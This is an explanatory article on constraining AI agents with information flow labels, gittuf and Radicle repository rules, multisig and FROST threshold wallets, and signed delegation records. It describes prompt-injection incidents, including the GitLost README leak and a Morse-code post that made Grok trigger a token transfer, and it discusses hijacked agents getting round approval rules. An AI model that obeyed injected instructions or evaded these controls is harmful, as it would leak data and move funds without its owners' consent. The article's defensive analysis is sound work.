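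### Tracking where private data goes

Preventing those leaks requires a check on what the agent writes. GitHub Next bases its design on information flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and to the programs that handle it. Integrity labels record how trustworthy something is, and secrecy labels record which private sources it came from. The rules for secrecy are:

```
read allowed if:   labels(file) are all in labels(agent)
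write allowed if:  labels(agent) are all in labels(destination)
```

In Noma's test, the agent would have needed the label "testlocal" to read the README in the private repository of the same name. A public issue has no secrecy labels, so an agent with that label couldn't have commented there. Without the label, it could have commented but not read the file. Either way, the agent couldn't have leaked the README, whatever the model had been persuaded to do.

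The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix. There may be no way to make a model ignore every malicious instruction, but code outside the model can still block the leak. That block would also stop an agent that had read one private file from posting even a thank-you on a public issue.

In June, GitHub was recording secrecy labels but not yet using them to block anything. Its documentation from that month describes a rule for deriving an agent's output policy from the repositories the agent could read. If an agent could read all repositories, the policy accepted every write, even though such an agent could leak the most.

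Noma told GitHub about GitLost before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation, which GitHub hadn't added by 8 July, according to The Next Web. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the risky configuration but had issued no security advisory or public statement. It's partly fair to call the problem a configuration mistake, since somebody had to grant the extra access, but a team could reasonably have expected GitHub's guardrails to make that access safe.

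GitHub (2026) also changed the code. On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, it merged a setting that lets teams opt out of default protections against moving private data to public places. Copilot wrote the change and a maintainer merged it. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the specification already included the protections, so GitHub may have planned them earlier. Teams can exempt particular tools or, unless a stricter mode is on, turn the protections off altogether. A team that wants its agent to answer public questions using private documentation will have a reason to use the setting, but will then depend on the model again to decide what it may reveal.

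## Repository rules that anyone can verify

A forge stores the rules about who may change a repository in the forge's own database. A developer who downloads the code doesn't get the rules and can't check whether the forge followed them. gittuf, an open-source security layer for git, puts the rules into signed files inside the repository, along with a signed log of changes. Anyone with a copy can then check every change against the rules. An AI agent can have its own key, and a rule can limit that key to one folder.

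### What a signed commit leaves open

Each git commit contains the hashes of the commits before it, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing every later hash. Developers can also sign their commits. But a branch such as "main" is only a small file that names the current commit, and git doesn't sign it. Someone who controls the server can change that file to name a commit from last month, before the developers fixed a security hole. The signatures will still be valid because the old commit is genuine.

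The forge's own rules have a different weakness. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski et al.) points out that one administrator can switch off a rule, push a change the rule would have blocked, and switch it back on. The forge's audit log may record this, but users can't check whether anyone has tampered with the log. Owners also can't log in with reduced rights for everyday work, so anyone who steals an owner's session gets all of the owner's powers.

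### Rule files, a log and approvals

In gittuf, the repository's owners first sign a file called the root of trust. It lists their public keys, sets how many of them must sign (two of three, for example), and lists the keys that may sign the main rule file. A new version of the root needs the number of signatures set in the previous version, from the keys listed there, so a single owner can't change it. New users have to get the first version through a channel they trust, or accept whatever they receive the first time they connect.

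Each rule names a branch, tag or folder, the keys that may change it, and the number of signatures required. The holders of those keys can authorise others by signing another rule file for the same area or part of it. In the paper's example, Alice controls the folder for an iPhone app and authorises Dana and George to change it too. She can't give them authority over the Android folder, and she can't override the rules she inherited.

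This limit seems weaker for thresholds. Dana can change the iPhone folder without Alice's signature, so satisfying one matching rule must be enough. Two people who jointly control a folder could therefore sign a rule file that lets a third person change it alone. Since version 0.9.0, owners have been able to set global rules that require a minimum number of signatures, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf*. Any company that relies on thresholds should probably set such rules.

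When someone pushes a change, their gittuf program adds an entry to the log and signs it with that person's key. The entry records the branch, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous entry. Changes to the rules go into the same log, so an owner can't weaken a rule, even briefly, without leaving a record that every user can see. A malicious forge could hide Alice's push from Bob, but Bob's next entry would then follow a log without hers. Alice's program would detect the mismatch, and the forge couldn't repair the log without Bob's key.

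In gittuf, each approval is a separate signed statement. It records the branch, the commit the branch pointed to before the change, and a hash of all the files as they should be afterwards. This means nobody can reuse an old approval to return the branch to an earlier state, or add a line to the patch after a colleague has approved it. gittuf counts these signatures individually and doesn't combine key shares into a joint signature.

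### An agent limited to the documentation

Suppose a company lets an agent update its documentation alone, but requires two of three named people to approve any change to "infra/", the folder that controls its servers. The rules might look like this in simplified form:

```
main branch   1 of {agent, Alice, Bob, Carol}
docs/*        1 of {agent, Alice, Bob, Carol}
infra/*       2 of {Alice, Bob, Carol}
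all files     2 of {Alice, Bob, Carol}
```

The last rule is easy to forget, but without it the agent could edit the billing code. According to gittuf's design document, rules only express restrictions, so any key may change a file that no rule covers. The last rule also has to be as strict as the one for "infra/", because it covers all files, including those in "infra/", and gittuf collects the authorised signers from every matching rule. If the last rule required only one person, that person could probably change "infra/" alone.

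A colleague's computer or the company's build system can now check three changes:

| Check | Agent edits docs/refunds.md | Agent also edits infra/deploy.yml | Bob edits infra/deploy.yml and Alice approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new log extend the old one? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did enough owners sign the current rules? | yes | yes | yes |
| May the signer of the log entry move "main"? | yes | yes | yes |
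| May the signers change every file affected? | yes | no | yes |
| Result | accepted | refused | accepted |

In the middle case, a prompt injection might have led the agent to change the server settings. The agent's signature is valid and the agent is allowed to update the main branch, but neither rule that covers "infra/deploy.yml" lists its key.

The right-hand column assumes that Alice's approval counts for folders as it does for branches. The research paper includes a folder rule that needs two signatures, but the design document doesn't specify how to count them. If the agent had drafted the server change, Bob or Alice would have to commit it again with their own key, because gittuf checks folder rules against the key that signed each commit.

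An ordinary forge doesn't check gittuf's rules, so it will already have accepted the push that gittuf refuses. Somebody who detects the violation then adds a log entry that marks the bad entry as invalid, and a commit that restores the last good version. They must also cancel any later changes to the branch, even valid ones, because these were built on the bad commit. Their authors can reapply them afterwards. LWN reports that a server that supports gittuf can reject the push before it reaches anyone else.

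To withdraw the agent's authority, the people in charge of the rule file sign a version without its key. Entries the agent signed before the change remain valid, and later ones fail verification. A thief with the key can't backdate an entry, because each one has a fixed place in the log. GitHub's "Verified" mark is less informative because GitHub stores it and never re-evaluates it, even if the owner revokes the signing key (*Git Hash Chain Malleability*, 2026).

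### Speed, and attacks it might have stopped

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the repositories of git itself and of Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. They created log entries for past merges and, for Kubernetes, wrote 30 folder rules covering almost 12,000 files, with keys for more than 2,400 contributors. gittuf increased storage by 0.7% to 3.6%. Verification took this long:

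| Pushes checked | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule only | Kubernetes, branch and folder rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 1.0 second | 2.9 seconds |
| 100 | 0.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.5 seconds | 22 seconds | 413 seconds |

The slowest average was 0.59 seconds per push, which is negligible for a developer who fetches a few changes at a time. Checking 1,000 pushes took almost seven minutes with folder rules, the kind that would confine an agent to the documentation. Later versions store earlier results on the user's computer, but an agent that starts every task in a fresh environment wouldn't have them unless somebody supplied them.

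The researchers also examined seven real attacks on source code and concluded that gittuf could protect against all of them. The analysis was only on paper, but it is convincing for attacks on the server. In one of these, intruders compromised the PHP programming language's server and added two malicious commits under the names of real maintainers. They didn't have the maintainers' keys, so they couldn't have written valid log entries.

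The analysis is less convincing for Gentoo, a version of Linux. An attacker took over an administrator's GitHub account, removed every developer's access and pushed malicious code. gittuf would have exposed the code, but the developers would have needed GitHub's help to correct the branch because they could no longer push. gittuf also would not have stopped the unauthorised Cline release, which bypassed the repository.

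gittuf has had a serious flaw of its own. NVD's *CVE-2026-44544 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that before version 0.14.0 anyone who could push to the log could bring back an older set of rules. Suppose the owners once let the agent change "infra/" and later removed that right. The agent could have added a log entry pointing to the old rules, and gittuf would have accepted them because the owners' signatures were still genuine.

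The attack works only if the old rules would still be valid under the current root keys, and it leaves an entry in the log. Version 0.14.0 gives each rule file a number that must rise by one with every change. vuln.today's *gittuf CVE-2026-44544* (2026) reproduces the project's advice to upgrade and then run a command that adds the number. The fix had still not reached some users by late October, when Debian's *gittuf* page listed version 0.9.0 in the operating system's stable release, with the flaw still open, although the project had reached 0.17.0.

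The project is still fairly young. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced in June that gittuf had moved up a stage in the foundation's programme for open-source security projects, shortly after its first beta release. When the research paper appeared in February 2025, some open-source projects were using gittuf, including gittuf itself, and Bloomberg was running a pilot. The design treats bots as ordinary key holders, so it can accommodate AI agents, but the paper's evaluation didn't include any.

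### Running the checks

Verification covers who signed a change and which files it touched, but not whether the change is good. The documentation agent could add instructions telling customers to install a malicious program and still pass every check. gittuf also doesn't control who can read a repository, so it wouldn't have prevented the GitLost leak.

Somebody also has to run the checks. One honest user is enough to detect a violation, but a build system that doesn't check will still release the bad code. The program is designed to verify changes whenever a user fetches them, but according to the design document, it didn't do this automatically as of May 2025. The check is probably most useful just before a build or release, when a failure can stop the code from reaching customers.

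Everyone who pushes should use gittuf. A push made without it creates no log entry, which leaves the branch open to pointer tampering until a gittuf user next pushes to it.

The forge could also withhold new log entries, so users keep seeing an old state. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of their analysis because developers talk to one another by email and chat and would soon notice. That is reasonable for people, but an agent that works overnight and contacts only the forge might not notice, and could keep using rules that the owners had already replaced.

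When a developer clicks "merge" on GitHub, GitHub makes the commit and moves the pointer, and no key in the company's rules signs the log entry. gittuf can import approvals from GitHub pull requests, but an approval isn't a signature on the merge itself. To avoid this problem, the developer can merge on their own computer, or the owners can give GitHub a key and list that key in the rules. If the rules require two signatures and GitHub's key counts as only one, an intruder at GitHub would still need a person's key.

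GitHub's Copilot cloud agent would be hard to fit into gittuf, because it can't run git commands directly and so couldn't write its own log entries. gittuf suits agents that a company runs itself.

A company can also stop bad changes before they reach the repository by putting a gatekeeper in front of it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) does this for an AI agent that writes proofs about software. The agent runs under a separate account that can't read the main repository's files, and it can ask the gatekeeper to run only eight commands. With these it can deliver work, but it can't approve its own merge or alter a signed ledger. Outsiders would have to trust the gatekeeper much as they trust a forge. The two methods would work well together, with the gatekeeper blocking bad changes and gittuf letting others check that it did.

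### Official branches without a central forge

Radicle is a forge with no central server. Each participant runs a node, a program that stores a copy of the repository and signs a list of the participant's own branch pointers, so two participants can have different "main" branches. A signed identity document names the repository's maintainers, called delegates, and sets a threshold. Radicle Garden's *Canonical References in Radicle* explains how each node uses these to work out the official branch for itself.

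Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are delegates with a threshold of two, and the repository has commits 1, 2 and 3 in a single line. Alice's copy has reached commit 3, Bob's is at 2 and Carol's is at 1. Commit 2 is official because it is the latest commit in at least two delegates' histories. When Bob moves to commit 3, the official branch moves there too. If the delegates' histories split and no newer commit appears in at least two of them, the official branch stays where it was.

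Radicle's rules cover branches and tags but not folders, so they can't express the limit on the documentation agent. The company would need a separate repository or branch for the documentation. When several patterns match, Radicle applies only the most specific one, which makes mistakes like the one with the "all files" rule less likely.

It would be safer for a company to name its agent's key in a rule for one branch than to make the agent a delegate. Delegates vote on the main branch, but a majority of them can also change the identity document. If Alice, Bob and the agent were the three delegates, Bob and a hijacked agent could remove Alice. By default, nodes fetch only the copies of delegates and of people they follow, so if the agent isn't a delegate, colleagues would have to follow it for its vote to count.

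Radicle had a replay flaw much like gittuf's. Before version 1.7.0, released in March, an attacker could present an old signed list of a user's pointers as the latest one. This could hide a security fix or make an active project look abandoned. Radicle's *Disclosure of Replay Attack Vulnerability in Signed References* (2026) explains that the signature covered the list but not its place in the history. Each new list now includes the hash of the previous entry. The team scanned about 7,000 repositories and found repeated lists in 199, although users can produce these innocently by undoing and redoing a change.

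### Agents on Radicle

Experiments with agents have barely started. *Radicle as an Agent-First VCS* (Research-Rachmaninov, 2026) proposed moving a small group's agents to Radicle, each with its own key. One agent would write code, another would run tests and a third would review the result, while a copy on GitHub would keep the work visible to people. The paper's author is listed as one of the group's agents, so its enthusiasm for the idea should be treated with some caution.

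Keys never expire under the plan, so a stolen key would work until the delegates removed it. The plan describes the lack of expiry as an advantage because nobody has to renew the keys. It also lets agents write, review and merge code without a person's approval. A threshold of two agents would offer little protection if the same prompt injection misled both the author and the reviewer.

The group tried the first stage two days later. According to Axiom's *Radicle Phase 1 Field Report* (2026), the software installed without trouble, but the command that sets up a repository prompted for input that a person was meant to type, rejected the branch name and gave unclear error messages. The coding agent couldn't get past this step. It never submitted a change, and the group never created keys for its agents, so the trial didn't test how agents would behave as delegates. Axiom, another agent listed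 in the proposal, still recommends continuing once a person has set up the repository.

Radicle's setup problem should be easy to fix. In *Notes on radicle*, independent user equalsraf (2026) had no trouble converting existing repositories, but found little guidance on the rules for official branches and edited the rules by hand. Radicle Garden's guide now covers those rules in detail. Radicle is still developing quickly and released version 1.9.0 in May (Radicle, 2026).

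According to *Agent identity meets a sovereign forge* (Pico, 2026), a company called AgentLair also connected its identity records for agents to Radicle keys that month. Someone who has a Radicle key can look up the agent it belongs to, and someone who knows the agent can look up its key. This would help delegates decide whether to give a key a vote, though they would have to trust AgentLair's records.

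## Requiring several signatures before an agent can spend

A company can usually undo a bad code change, but a cryptocurrency payment is final once the network has confirmed it. Algithami (2026) writes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, that anyone who can sign for a cryptocurrency wallet controls its money, which has pushed designers towards wallets that need several signers. An agent can be one of those signers, so that it can propose payments but can't make them alone.

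### An agent as one of three signers

Safe is a widely used shared wallet that releases money only when enough of its listed owners have signed. It is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a wallet owned by an agent and two people, in which any two owners can approve a payment.

Suppose the other owners are Alice and Bob, and the agent wants to pay a $2,000 invoice from the testing service:

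1. The agent's program writes out the payment, including the recipient and the amount, and signs its hash.
2. The program sends both to Safe's transaction service, which puts the payment in a queue.
3. Alice sees the payment in Safe's app and signs it with her own key, or leaves it unsigned.
4. Once there are two signatures, anyone can submit the payment to the network. The contract checks that the signatures match the payment and come from two different owners, then sends the money.

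Someone who tricks the agent or steals its key gets only one of the two required signatures and still needs Alice's. Safe concludes that nobody can compromise the wallet by convincing the agent to make a malicious payment, but an attacker could have the agent propose a payment that looks routine and hope that Alice approves it. Safe estimates that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours. A person must also approve every payment, whereas a user signs an open payment mandate once before leaving.

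Safe recommends rules of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7, with more owners than the threshold so that one lost key doesn't lock up the money. The agent's signature counts as much as a person's, which reduces the number of people who have to approve:

| Rule, with the agent as one owner | Fewest people who must approve | Keys the owners can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 |

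The agent signs everything it proposes, so its signature isn't evidence that anyone checked the payment. A company that wants two people to approve each payment needs to either require at least three signatures or let the agent draft payments without giving it a key.

Alice and Bob can withdraw the agent's authority by signing a transaction that removes its key from the list of owners. Since one contract checks every payment, they don't have to notify other services, and the agent's signatures on payments still in the queue stop counting. But changing the list needs only the usual two signatures, so a hijacked agent could remove Bob if it got Alice to sign the change by mistake.

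### Splitting one key into shares

Safe's contract counts separate signatures, as gittuf does for code changes. The alternative, which is based on secret sharing, is to split a single private key into shares whose holders together produce one signature.

Suppose the key is 5. To keep the numbers small, all the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The person setting up the shares picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the key:

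```
f(x) = 5 + 3x   (mod 17)

agent's share:  f(1) = 8
Alice's share:  f(2) = 11
Bob's share:    f(3) = 14
```

Any two points determine the line. The agent and Bob can calculate its slope, (14 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 3, and go back one step from 8 to find the key, 8 − 3 = 5. The agent can't learn anything about the key from its own share, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through 8 at x = 1. If the key were 2, for example, the slope would be 6. A rule that requires three holders uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

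The agent and Bob can also recover the key by giving each share a weight and adding the results:

```
3/2 × 8  −  1/2 × 14  =  12 − 7  =  5
```

The weights depend only on which holders take part. Alice and Bob would use different weights and get the same 5.

Recovering the key creates a new risk because the computer that does it then holds the whole key and can sign anything. If the agent controls that computer, one successful prompt injection could let an attacker steal the key.

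### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST lets the holders sign without ever putting the key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify it in a document known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, a common type in which the signer calculates:

```
response = random number + challenge × key
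```

The signer uses a new secret random number for each signature. The challenge is a hash of the message, the public key and a commitment, a public value that fixes the random number without revealing it.

Signing in FROST takes two rounds. In the first, each participant picks random numbers and publishes commitments to them. In the second, everyone can compute the same challenge, and each participant returns a partial response based on their own share. A coordinator then adds the partial responses together.

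Suppose the challenge is 4, the agent's random number is 6 and Bob's is 9. Their weighted shares are 12 and −7, as before:

```
agent:  6 + 4 × 12    =  54  =  3    (mod 17)
Bob:    9 + 4 × (−7)  = −19  = 15    (mod 17)
total:  3 + 15        =  18  =  1    (mod 17)

with the whole key:
        (6 + 9) + 4 × 5  =  35  =  1    (mod 17)
```

The total is what the whole key would have produced, but no computer ever calculated the 5. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits. Each FROST participant also uses two random numbers, which the protocol ties to the message and the list of participants. Without this link, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once might be able to combine the partial responses into a forged signature.

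According to the developer group Blockchain Commons, the holders can create their shares separately, so that nobody ever has the full key. Some FROST software also lets a "trusted dealer" create the key and split it, but the dealer could keep a copy. A company that used its agent's machine as the dealer would lose most of the benefit of requiring several signatures.

### Joint signatures that hide the signers

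In the example, Alice and Bob would have produced the same total as the agent and Bob if their random numbers had also added up to 15. A verifier can therefore check the finished signature but can't tell from it who signed. *FedPoP* (2025), which uses threshold signatures to show who took part in training a shared model, lists this as a standard security property.

Blockchain Commons points out that when a wallet uses joint signatures, the public ledger shows one key and one signature whatever the threshold, which improves privacy and lowers fees. A joint signature also works with any service that accepts ordinary Schnorr signatures, because the service doesn't have to count signatures.

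A FROST signature doesn't show who took part in signing, which is a serious drawback when a company investigates a bad payment. The company can't tell from the signature whether the agent took part or Alice and Bob signed without it, whereas Safe's signatures show which owners' keys approved the payment. A FROST coordinator can log the participants, but the log is only as reliable as the coordinator.

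One possible compromise is TAPS, a scheme by Boneh and Komlo that *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) describes. The public learns nothing about the signers, but whoever holds a special tracing key can identify them. This would suit a company that wants to hide its approval process from outsiders but still know when its agent has signed.

Removing a signer also works differently when the key is split into shares. Blockchain Commons says the holders can replace their shares, remove a member or change the threshold without moving any money. To remove the agent, Alice and Bob might switch to the line 5 + 9x, which gives them new shares of 6 and 15 for the same key. Combining the agent's old share, 8, with Bob's new one would then give 13 instead of 5. But Bob has to delete his old share, 14, because someone who found it in a backup could combine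 it with the agent's old share to recover the key. Safe's contract avoids this problem because it stops accepting the removed key.

### Thresholds for sub-agents

A company can also set a signing threshold for its sub-agents. It might give keys to a purchasing agent, a price-checking agent and an invoice-checking agent, and require two of the three to sign each payment. This is fast and protects against the theft of one key or a prompt injection that reaches only one agent, but payments can go through without a person's approval.

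Alternatively, the company can give the purchasing agent a co-signer, so that neither can pay alone. The co-signer might be a person, or ordinary software that checks the recipient and the amount. The purchasing agent then can't avoid the check by persuading another agent to sign, but payments stop whenever the co-signer is unavailable.

An ordinary k-of-n rule can't require a particular signer, because it treats all the keys alike. If the company put two agents and one person into a 2-of-3 wallet, the agents could spend without the person. To prevent this, the threshold has to be higher than the number of agents. It also shouldn't exceed the number of people, or the people won't be able to move the money if the agents fail. With two agents, the smallest wallet that meets both conditions has three people and a 3-of-5 rule.

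OpenAgents, a project planning a marketplace for agents, proposes a FROST key with a 2-of-3 rule. The agent would hold one share, the marketplace another, and a guardian the third. The marketplace would sign only what its policy allows, and the guardian would help recover the key if somebody lost a share. But any two shares are enough to sign, so the agent and the guardian could sign something the marketplace had refused. The marketplace and the guardian could also sign in the agent's name without the agent's share. Keeping the guardian's share offline except for recovery would reduce both risks.

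OpenAgents also says agents could change their set of signers by publishing a new configuration. The change would have to require more than the agent's own approval, or a hijacked agent could switch to a more lenient policy signer.

Fernandez (2026) built and tested a k-of-n rule for the related problem of deciding whether a stopped agent may restart, described in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*. The agent stops when its monitoring fails or its behaviour drifts too far from normal, and it can't restart by itself. Registered people have to sign a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate. Each signature covers both the decision and the system's record of what went wrong.

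The experiment used keys registered to three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran each of seven scenarios 1,000 times:

| Signatures supplied | Signatures required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | accepted |
| Alice | 2 | refused |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | refused |
| Alice, plus a forged signature for Bob | 2 | refused |
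| Alice, counted twice | 2 | refused |

All 7,000 trials gave the expected result, which shows that the software correctly counts valid signatures from different registered keys. As with Prakash's tests of AIP, the large number of trials adds little. The experiment didn't test judgement, because no signer had to decide whether a request deserved approval. Fernandez acknowledges that a key holder's signature on a malicious decision would still be valid. None of the keys belonged to an agent, so the results also don't show how well agents would check one another.

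In another test, Fernandez submitted the same signed approval 1,000 times within the five minutes it was valid. The software accepted all 1,000 copies. When Fernandez had it keep a list of used approvals, it accepted only one. A threshold therefore doesn't prevent duplicate payments unless the system also accepts each approval only once.

These designs are at different stages:

| Design | Status |
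|---|---|
| Safe wallet with an agent as an owner | available, with sample code |
| FROST | published specification and working software libraries |
| Fernandez's approval rule | prototype, tested with simulated events |
| OpenAgents' shared key | planned and specified |

### Signers who make the same mistakes

A threshold protects against bad decisions only if the signers don't all make the same ones. Suppose three signers each wrongly approve 10% of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent. A 2-of-3 rule lets a bad payment through if exactly two signers are wrong or if all three are:

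```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9  +  0.1³  =  0.028
```

The rule passes 2.8% of bad payments, much better than one signer's 10%. Now suppose half of each signer's mistakes have a cause that fools all three, such as a convincing fake invoice. Five per cent of bad payments then get through every time. For the other 95%, each signer has to be wrong independently about 5.3% of the time to keep the overall rate at 10%. Writing q for that 5.3%:

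```
0.05  +  0.95 × (3q² × (1 − q) + q³)  ≈  0.058
```

The 2-of-3 rule now passes about 5.8%. Other rules lose even more of their advantage:

| Rule | Bad payments approved, independent mistakes | Bad payments approved, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more signers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%. These numbers are invented, and they probably understate the risk from deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for a payment that will fool every signer rather than sending bad ones at random.

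Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on results from Hugging Face and 71 on results from HELM, two public collections of benchmark scores. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, about double the baselines or higher. One pair of related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

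These percentages are only indirect evidence about approvals. A co-signer can only approve or refuse, so two models that are both wrong about a payment will always agree. The percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same payment, which is the main concern here. The paper also found correlated errors when 20 models scored résumés, a task closer to an approval decision.

The paper's most worrying finding is that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Better models should still make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all the signers. Using models from different companies probably helps somewhat. GitHub saw a modest gain when it combined OpenAI and Anthropic models to review code.

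Giving the signers different information is likely to help more than using agents from different developers. If three agents read the same fake invoice, all three may approve it, whoever made them. A co-signer that ignores the invoice and looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records would have to make a different mistake to approve the payment.

### Three losses

In three recent thefts, approval failed even though every key worked as designed. Only the Grok case involved an AI agent, but the other two affected Safe wallets with several signers, the kind Safe recommends for agents.

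| Case | Date | Approximate loss | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankr | May 2026 | $150,000–$200,000, most of it later returned | one public command |
| Humanity Protocol | June 2026 | $36 million | three signatures on at least one blockchain |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | at least three signatures |

**Grok and Bankr.** Bankr runs a bot that carries out cryptocurrency commands posted on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and had created one for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text tagged Bankr's bot and told it to send the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, and the bot sent them from Grok's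 wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000.

Nobody stole a key. The original post has been deleted, so this account relies on reports and surviving posts. According to Bankr's developer, an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr lost the block when it rewrote the software. The developer said 80% of the money had been returned.

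The theft shows what can happen when one misled system can authorise a payment alone. A person asked to approve a transfer of 3 billion tokens to an unknown address would probably have refused, but a second language model reading the same conversation might have made the same mistake. Bankr also had simpler controls, including a list of permitted recipients, but it had created Grok's wallet automatically, so perhaps nobody had thought to set them up.

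**Humanity Protocol**, a digital identity project, used Safe wallets on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Humanity Protocol (2026) reported that an attacker stole three of the six owners' keys on Ethereum and three of five on BNB Smart Chain, enough to control both wallets. By its count, the attacker stole or created about 447 million of the project's H tokens. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* summarises the project's finding that one computer held backups of all six keys and of another wallet's key, apparently by accident. Every transaction had valid signatures, and the project found no bug in Safe.

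The security firm Quantstamp, which Humanity Protocol hired to investigate, gives a somewhat different account in its *Investigation Summary* (2026). It says the attacker sent a director a fake email from a cryptocurrency exchange, installed malware on his Windows computer and copied the keys. Quantstamp agrees that three Safe keys on BNB Smart Chain came from that computer, but says the attacker used a single account key on Ethereum instead of three Safe keys. If Quantstamp is right about Ethereum, the attacker never had to meet the signing threshold there.

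The BNB Smart Chain wallet required three signatures but gave little more protection than a wallet with one key, because one computer held enough keys to meet the threshold. Fernandez's software would have accepted the stolen keys too, since they were different and all registered, and a signature doesn't show where its key was stored. A company whose agent is a signer should therefore keep its human signers' keys, including backups, off any machine the agent can reach.

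The three stolen keys to Humanity Protocol's Ethereum wallet all belonged to its original owners. The project had added three new owners in July 2025 but kept the old ones and left the threshold at three signatures, so the original keys were still enough to control the wallet. Removing even one of those three keys beforehand, or raising the threshold to four, would have prevented anyone from taking over the wallet with the stolen keys alone.

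On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from the company's offline reserves. Bybit (2025) says attackers had disguised the transaction on the signing screen, and that it lost over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to the wallet team's findings, relayed by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer, and outside researchers had found no flaw in Safe's contracts.

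*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered Safe's web application so that it behaved normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer. The signers probably saw the expected transfer on the web page, but they signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Their signing devices may have shown the difference, but only as technical data that was hard to read.

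The signers were separate people with separate keys, but they all relied on the same web application. The application was a shared cause of failure, as in the 5.8% example, and it misled everyone whose signature the wallet needed. Adding more signers who used the same application probably wouldn't have helped.

This matters for agents because Safe's documentation tells people to review the agent's proposals in the same app. Safe rebuilt its systems after the theft, and its service now rejects a proposal if the signature doesn't match the payment, but people would still be vulnerable if attackers again controlled what the page displayed. It would be safer for at least one person to check the payment on a separate device that shows its details in readable form.

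Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. A software co-signer could do this job well by reading the raw transaction instead of the web page and refusing anything except a plain transfer to an approved address. It would have rejected the Bybit transaction. But the wallet would have to require the co-signer's approval for every payment, because under an ordinary k-of-n rule the deceived signers could have reached the threshold without it.

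## What signed records prove about responsibility

After a bad payment or a leaked file, the people involved may disagree about who authorised what. A task can pass through several agents before one of them acts, and each company controls its own logs. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to provide better evidence. In one, a record of a person's approval stays attached to the task. In the other, the user signs the limits and the agent's instructions before work begins.

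### A record that travels with the task

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes the first, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. An HDP token doesn't give an agent access to anything, so the agent still needs ordinary credentials. The token records who approved the task, what they approved and which agents have handled it since. For the billing bug, a simplified version might look like this:

```
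header      session 4471, expires in 24 hours
principal   developer
scope       "fix the rounding error in invoices"
            tools: read, push, test
            at most 3 hops
hop 1       coding agent: "find and fix the error"
hop 2       testing agent: "run the billing tests"
```

A hop is one agent's entry in the delegation chain. The issuer, the system that creates the token, signs the developer's approval before any agent has added a hop. Each later signature covers everything before it:

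```
root  = sign(header, principal, scope, empty chain)
sig_1 = sign(root, hop 1)
sig_2 = sign(root, hop 1, sig_1, hop 2)
```

Anyone who receives the token checks it in seven steps:

1. The protocol version is one they support.
2. The token hasn't expired.
3. The root signature is valid.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop's signature is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the approval allows.
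7. The token belongs to the current session.

Checking the token requires only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and a clock. Dalugoda says that checking a ten-hop chain takes less than 2 milliseconds and that a token holding such a chain is about 4 to 8 kilobytes.

If someone changes "read, push, test" to "read, push, delete", the root signature fails. Changing hop 1 invalidates both hop signatures. But if the testing agent deletes hop 2, the last hop, the shorter record still passes all seven steps, because no later signature depends on the missing entry. Dalugoda says that removing any hop makes verification fail, which is true only if another hop follows it. A service could detect the deletion by requiring the last hop to name the agent making the request, and by checking that agent's identity separately.

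In version 0.1, the issuer's key also signs every hop. The signature on hop 2 therefore shows that the issuer recorded the testing agent's involvement, not that the testing agent took part. Dalugoda acknowledges this and plans to give each agent its own key in version 0.2.

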